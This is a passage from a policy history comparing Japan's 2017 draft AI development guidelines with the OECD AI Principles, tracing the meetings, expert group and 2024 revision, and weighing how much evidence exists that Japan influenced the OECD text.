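Japan took its ideas to the OECD before the Conference had written a draft. On 17 November 2016, less than three weeks after the Conference first met, the OECD held a Technology Foresight Forum on AI. Susumu Hirano, who led the drafting subcommittee, and Tatsuya Kurosaka, one of its members, described the Conference's work there. According to the Ministry, OECD staff and delegates from member countries supported international discussion of guidelines for AI development.

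In December 2016, the Ministry's secretariat sketched the draft as an annex to an OECD Council recommendation. At the same time, it planned a second recommendation, with guidelines for the providers and end users of AI. It wanted the OECD's help with both sets of guidelines, and the recommendations would have specified when and how governments should review them.

### From Tokyo to Turin and Paris

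The Ministry sought support for guidelines in the spring of 2017. At a private-sector meeting of the US–Japan dialogue on the internet economy on 5 April, shortly after the Tokyo forum, American participants strongly supported drawing up guidelines. The Ministry also reported on the forum to the OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy, which met from 17 to 19 May. Delegates and OECD staff favoured working towards guidelines within the OECD itself. The Ministry is the source for both reactions, and it had an interest in presenting them as favourable.

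At their summit in Taormina on 26 and 27 May, the G7 leaders issued an action plan that described the development and use of AI as a driver of inclusive growth. They left further discussion to the ministers who would meet in Turin in September. The Conference hoped the finished draft would inform that meeting, a conference in Paris in October and a session of the digital economy committee in November.

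Makiko Yamada, a vice-minister at the Ministry who had been in charge of the 2016 G7 discussion, discussed these events at a United Nations forum in Berlin in November 2019. According to the live captions, which contain errors (Internet Governance Forum, *OF #39 Artificial Intelligence*, 2019), she said that the Italian and French presidencies of the G7 had continued and deepened the discussion that Japan began. She did not report any G7 agreement on the nine principles.

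The Paris conference, *AI: Intelligent Machines, Smart Policies*, had a clearer result. The Ministry had planned it as a joint event with the OECD, and Yamada listed it among the OECD activities that the Ministry supported. More than 300 experts and policymakers attended. In the background note to its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the OECD names the Foresight Forum and the Paris conference as the first steps in its work on AI. It does not mention that members of the Conference spoke at the Forum, that the Ministry backed the Paris event, or that the draft existed.

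### The expert group

In May 2018, ten months after the Conference released the draft, the digital economy committee agreed to form an expert group. The group was to work out what principles for trustworthy AI should cover, so that the committee could prepare a recommendation the following year. The group had more than 50 members from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society. They met in Paris in September and November 2018, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2019 and in Dubai that February.

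The OECD lists two members of the group from Japan, Osamu Sudoh, who chaired the Conference, and Hirano. Both had led work on the draft. Kentaro Kotsuki, a director at the Ministry's research institute, is listed among the other contributors. The group's chair, Wonki Min of South Korea, had spoken at the Tokyo forum as head of the digital economy committee. Another member, Cyrus Hodes, had joined a panel at the forum and now advised the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI.

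The people who wrote the draft could therefore put its ideas directly to the OECD. But they were only two of the group's more than 50 members, and neither led either of the subgroups on the list. A Mexican regulator and a Slovenian researcher moderated the subgroup on what AI is, and an American official and a French researcher moderated the one on the life cycle of AI systems. The OECD describes the group's final paper as mainly setting out a shared understanding of those two subjects.

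The committee used that paper to write the recommendation and approved the text at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019. The OECD Council adopted it on 22 May. Karine Perset of the OECD told the Berlin forum that the 36 members and six partner countries had signed up to it.

Japan chaired the G20, a forum of large economies that includes China and India, in the same year and used its presidency to spread the OECD's text rather than its own. The G20's trade and digital ministers met in Japan on 8 and 9 June and issued AI principles drawn from the OECD's, according to Digital Watch's *G20 Digital Economy Ministers endorse AI principles*. The G20 leaders welcomed the principles in Osaka later that month. When Perset called the G20 and OECD principles similar, Yoichi Iida, the Japanese official who had led the G20 talks, corrected her and said they were identical.

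### The two texts compared

In 2019 the OECD adopted five principles for everyone who plays an active part in developing or running AI, and five recommendations for governments. The table matches the draft's nine principles with the closest parts of the OECD text.

| Principle in the draft | Closest part of the OECD text of 2019 |
|---|---|
| Collaboration | No principle; governments should promote technical standards for interoperable AI |
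| Transparency | Transparency and explainability |
| Controllability | No principle; "capacity for human determination" is one example of a safeguard |
| Safety and security | Robustness, security and safety |
| Privacy | One of the values listed under human-centred values and fairness |
| Ethics | Human-centred values and fairness |
| User assistance | No principle; some overlap with transparency |
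| Accountability | Accountability |

Even where the headings match, the content often differs. The Conference's transparency principle concerns what developers can verify and explain about a system. The OECD's starts from the people a system affects, who should know when they are dealing with AI, including at work, and be able to understand the outcome and challenge it. It covers someone refused a loan by a bank that uses AI, even if that person never used the system. The Conference's idea of verification is closer to the OECD's request for traceability, meaning records of the data, processes and decisions behind a system's results.

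On accountability, the Conference asked developers to try to answer to users and other stakeholders, mostly by explaining and listening. The OECD holds those who build or run AI accountable for whether it works properly and whether they respect the other principles. A developer who honestly explained a faulty system would have done much of what the Conference asked, but would still have to answer for the fault under the OECD's principle.

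The OECD's wording is also firmer. It says that those responsible should "ensure traceability" and manage risks systematically throughout a system's life, while in the draft the Conference mostly asked developers to pay attention. The OECD still limits many of its requests to what suits the context and the state of the art, much as the Conference expected developers to do only what was possible or reasonable. Unlike the draft, the OECD's text is also a political commitment, and governments that adhere to it are expected to do their best to implement it.

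Collaboration, controllability and user assistance did not become OECD principles. The OECD kept part of the collaboration principle but addressed it to governments instead of developers. The OECD principles have no equivalent of the Conference's advice on opening interfaces, licensing patents, or providing easy-to-use controls and nudges. The 2019 text also included no recommendation that anyone be able to stop, disconnect or repair an AI system.

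The OECD added a good deal to what was in the draft. Its first principle is inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being, which covers inequality and the natural environment. The closest idea in the draft is the aim of a human-centred society whose benefits everyone shares, which the Conference made a basic philosophy rather than a principle for developers. The OECD also named the rule of law, democratic values and labour rights, and it put fairness in a heading, whereas the Conference had covered it under ethics. Its recommendations to governments cover investment in research, data sharing and support for workers who lose their jobs to AI.

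The two texts also differ in scope. The OECD's 2019 definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. The draft requires that a system learn and be able to connect to a network, but the OECD definition requires neither. The OECD also addressed the organisations that build, deploy and operate AI together, whereas the Ministry had planned separate guidelines for users. Carolyn Nguyen of Microsoft, a member of the expert group, told the Internet Governance Forum that this recognition of every participant's role made the process unique.

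The secretariat's sketch of the legal form was partly right. The OECD did choose a Council recommendation, with principles in one part and advice to governments in another, but it put both in the main text and attached no annex of explanations. The Council often issues its standards as recommendations, so this choice is weak evidence of Japanese influence. The preamble also cites OECD texts on privacy, cryptography and digital security, the three fields the secretariat had studied for models, but an OECD committee would probably have cited them anyway.

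### Controllability and the 2024 revision

The OECD has revised its text twice. In November 2023 it changed the definition of an AI system, partly to recognise that some systems continue to evolve after deployment. The Conference had based its definition on that ability, but the OECD treats it as only one way in which AI systems differ, so a system that never changes after deployment still counts as AI.

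The May 2024 revision brought the OECD AI Principles closer to the draft's principle of controllability. The OECD now calls for mechanisms to ensure that AI systems that risk causing undue harm or behave in undesired ways can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed". The secretariat's December 2016 paper had listed stopping, disconnecting and repairing a system as ways to keep control of it.

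Both lists deal with a system that has started to go wrong, and both include repair, but their other measures differ. The OECD also lists overriding a system, which puts a person's command above the system's own decision and may leave it running, and decommissioning it, which means retiring it. The OECD does not mention disconnection, the remedy most closely tied to the Conference's concern with networks. In its summary of the changes, the OECD also says that these measures should happen through human interaction, whereas the Conference allowed for supervision by other AI that people trust.

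In its report to ministers before the revision, the OECD (2024) attributed the new wording to discussions about people losing control of AI at the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and did not point to Japan. It expected the subject to come up again at summits in South Korea and France. The Conference had worried about the same danger more than six years earlier, so the draft anticipated the change, but there is no evidence that the draft caused it.

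### The evidence for influence

People at the OECD have credited Japan with starting the organisation's work on AI. Perset told the Berlin forum that this work began after the 2016 G7 meeting, when Japan encouraged the OECD to carry out analysis and hold events. She said those events produced broad agreement that high-level principles were needed. An OECD official named Sheehan likewise told Japan SPOTLIGHT that the work had begun in 2016 "with a good push from Japan".

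Both were speaking to Japanese hosts or colleagues, which may have made them generous. But their account fits the dates, since the Foresight Forum took place seven months after Takamatsu, and it fits the record of Japanese support for the Paris conference. It is good evidence that Japan helped put AI on the OECD's agenda. Neither said that the expert group had worked from the draft.

Japanese officials have made similar claims. Two days after the Council adopted the recommendation, Japan's Permanent Delegation to the OECD said in *OECD recommendation on Artificial Intelligence adopted (22 May 2019)* (2019) that Japan had actively supported the study of AI at the OECD since 2016. Yamada went further in Berlin. She showed the audience a Japanese list beside the OECD's principles, pointed to how much they shared, and called the Japanese list "not bad for the first trial".

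She showed the list of eight principles from Takamatsu and did not mention the July 2017 version. So even in its own account of its influence, Japan credited the minister's one-page handout. This makes sense if Japan's main contribution was to start the discussion, because the handout did that before the Conference existed.

Shared themes are not enough to establish whether the draft shaped the OECD's text, because many organisations had called for transparent, safe and accountable AI by the time the expert group met. In September 2016, for example, a committee of the British House of Commons listed verification, transparent decision-making, bias reduction, accountability, privacy and safety among the issues to watch. That month the Partnership on AI also published commitments on privacy, security and understandable systems. Microsoft, IBM and DeepMind, co-founders of the Partnership, had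 people in the expert group, as did the IEEE. If Sudoh and Hirano argued for accountability there, others probably did too.

Japan can claim to have been early, but that does not show that others copied it. The OECD's phrase "dignity and autonomy" is close to the Conference's "human dignity and individual autonomy", but it could have come from elsewhere, such as the European Parliament's February 2017 resolution on robots, which named both values.

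The OECD did not adopt the parts of the draft that others did not share, such as a principle of collaboration, a definition limited to AI that learns and can join a network, and the advice on nudges. These parts are a better test of influence than the shared ones because the draft would have been their obvious source. The Japanese members may still have affected the wording in ways that the published texts don't reveal, and the minutes of the expert group's meetings might show this. The published evidence makes a good case that the draft influenced the agenda, but only a weak case that it influenced the wording.

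The draft came out almost two years before the OECD AI Principles, so it cannot have been written to implement them. Later OECD descriptions can give that impression, but they reflect a similarity noticed afterwards. The draft's entry on the OECD's policy website links it to nine of the ten OECD principles and recommendations. The OECD's 2024 report lists it among national guidelines that are "largely aligned" with the principles, as an example of how countries ensure trustworthy AI.

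Hiroki Habuka, a Japanese specialist in AI regulation, also found a resemblance, but to a different Japanese text, the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI. His paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, *Japan's Approach to AI Regulation and Its Impact on the 2023 G7*, begins its account of Japan's AI principles with that text, in 2019.

### Japan after the draft

The Japanese government's Social Principles are guidance for society as a whole and start from human dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. Habuka compared them with the OECD's because both treat such values as goals to achieve through AI, not just as reasons to restrict it. The seven principles include education, fair competition and innovation, but the draft's principles of controllability, collaboration and user assistance are no longer headings. Japan had therefore moved away from the same parts of the draft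 as the OECD.

The Conference completed its planned guidance for users, the AI Utilization Guidelines, in the same year. In April 2024 the Ministry and the economy ministry merged the draft, the utilization guidelines and the economy ministry's own governance guidelines into the AI Guidelines for Business. These cover developers, providers and business users all together, as the OECD had done in 2019. They are also voluntary. Habuka's *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action* (CSIS, 2025) cites them as the existing guidance on risk management for companies.

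Japan raised AI guidance at the G7 again when it next held the presidency, in 2023. In February of that year, Habuka had warned that the members were divided, with France, Germany, Italy and Canada moving towards binding rules for AI, while Japan, the United Kingdom and, for the time being, the United States preferred voluntary guidance. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI (Japan Up Close, 2024). Like the 2017 draft, the code gave developers voluntary guidance, but this time the G7 adopted it.

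The Hiroshima process also influenced the OECD's text more clearly than the draft had. The OECD sent G7 members a questionnaire to support the process, and reused the questions about the opportunities and risks of advanced AI when it prepared the 2024 revision. It then cited the G7's priorities for generative AI as one reason to add references to misinformation and disinformation to its principles.
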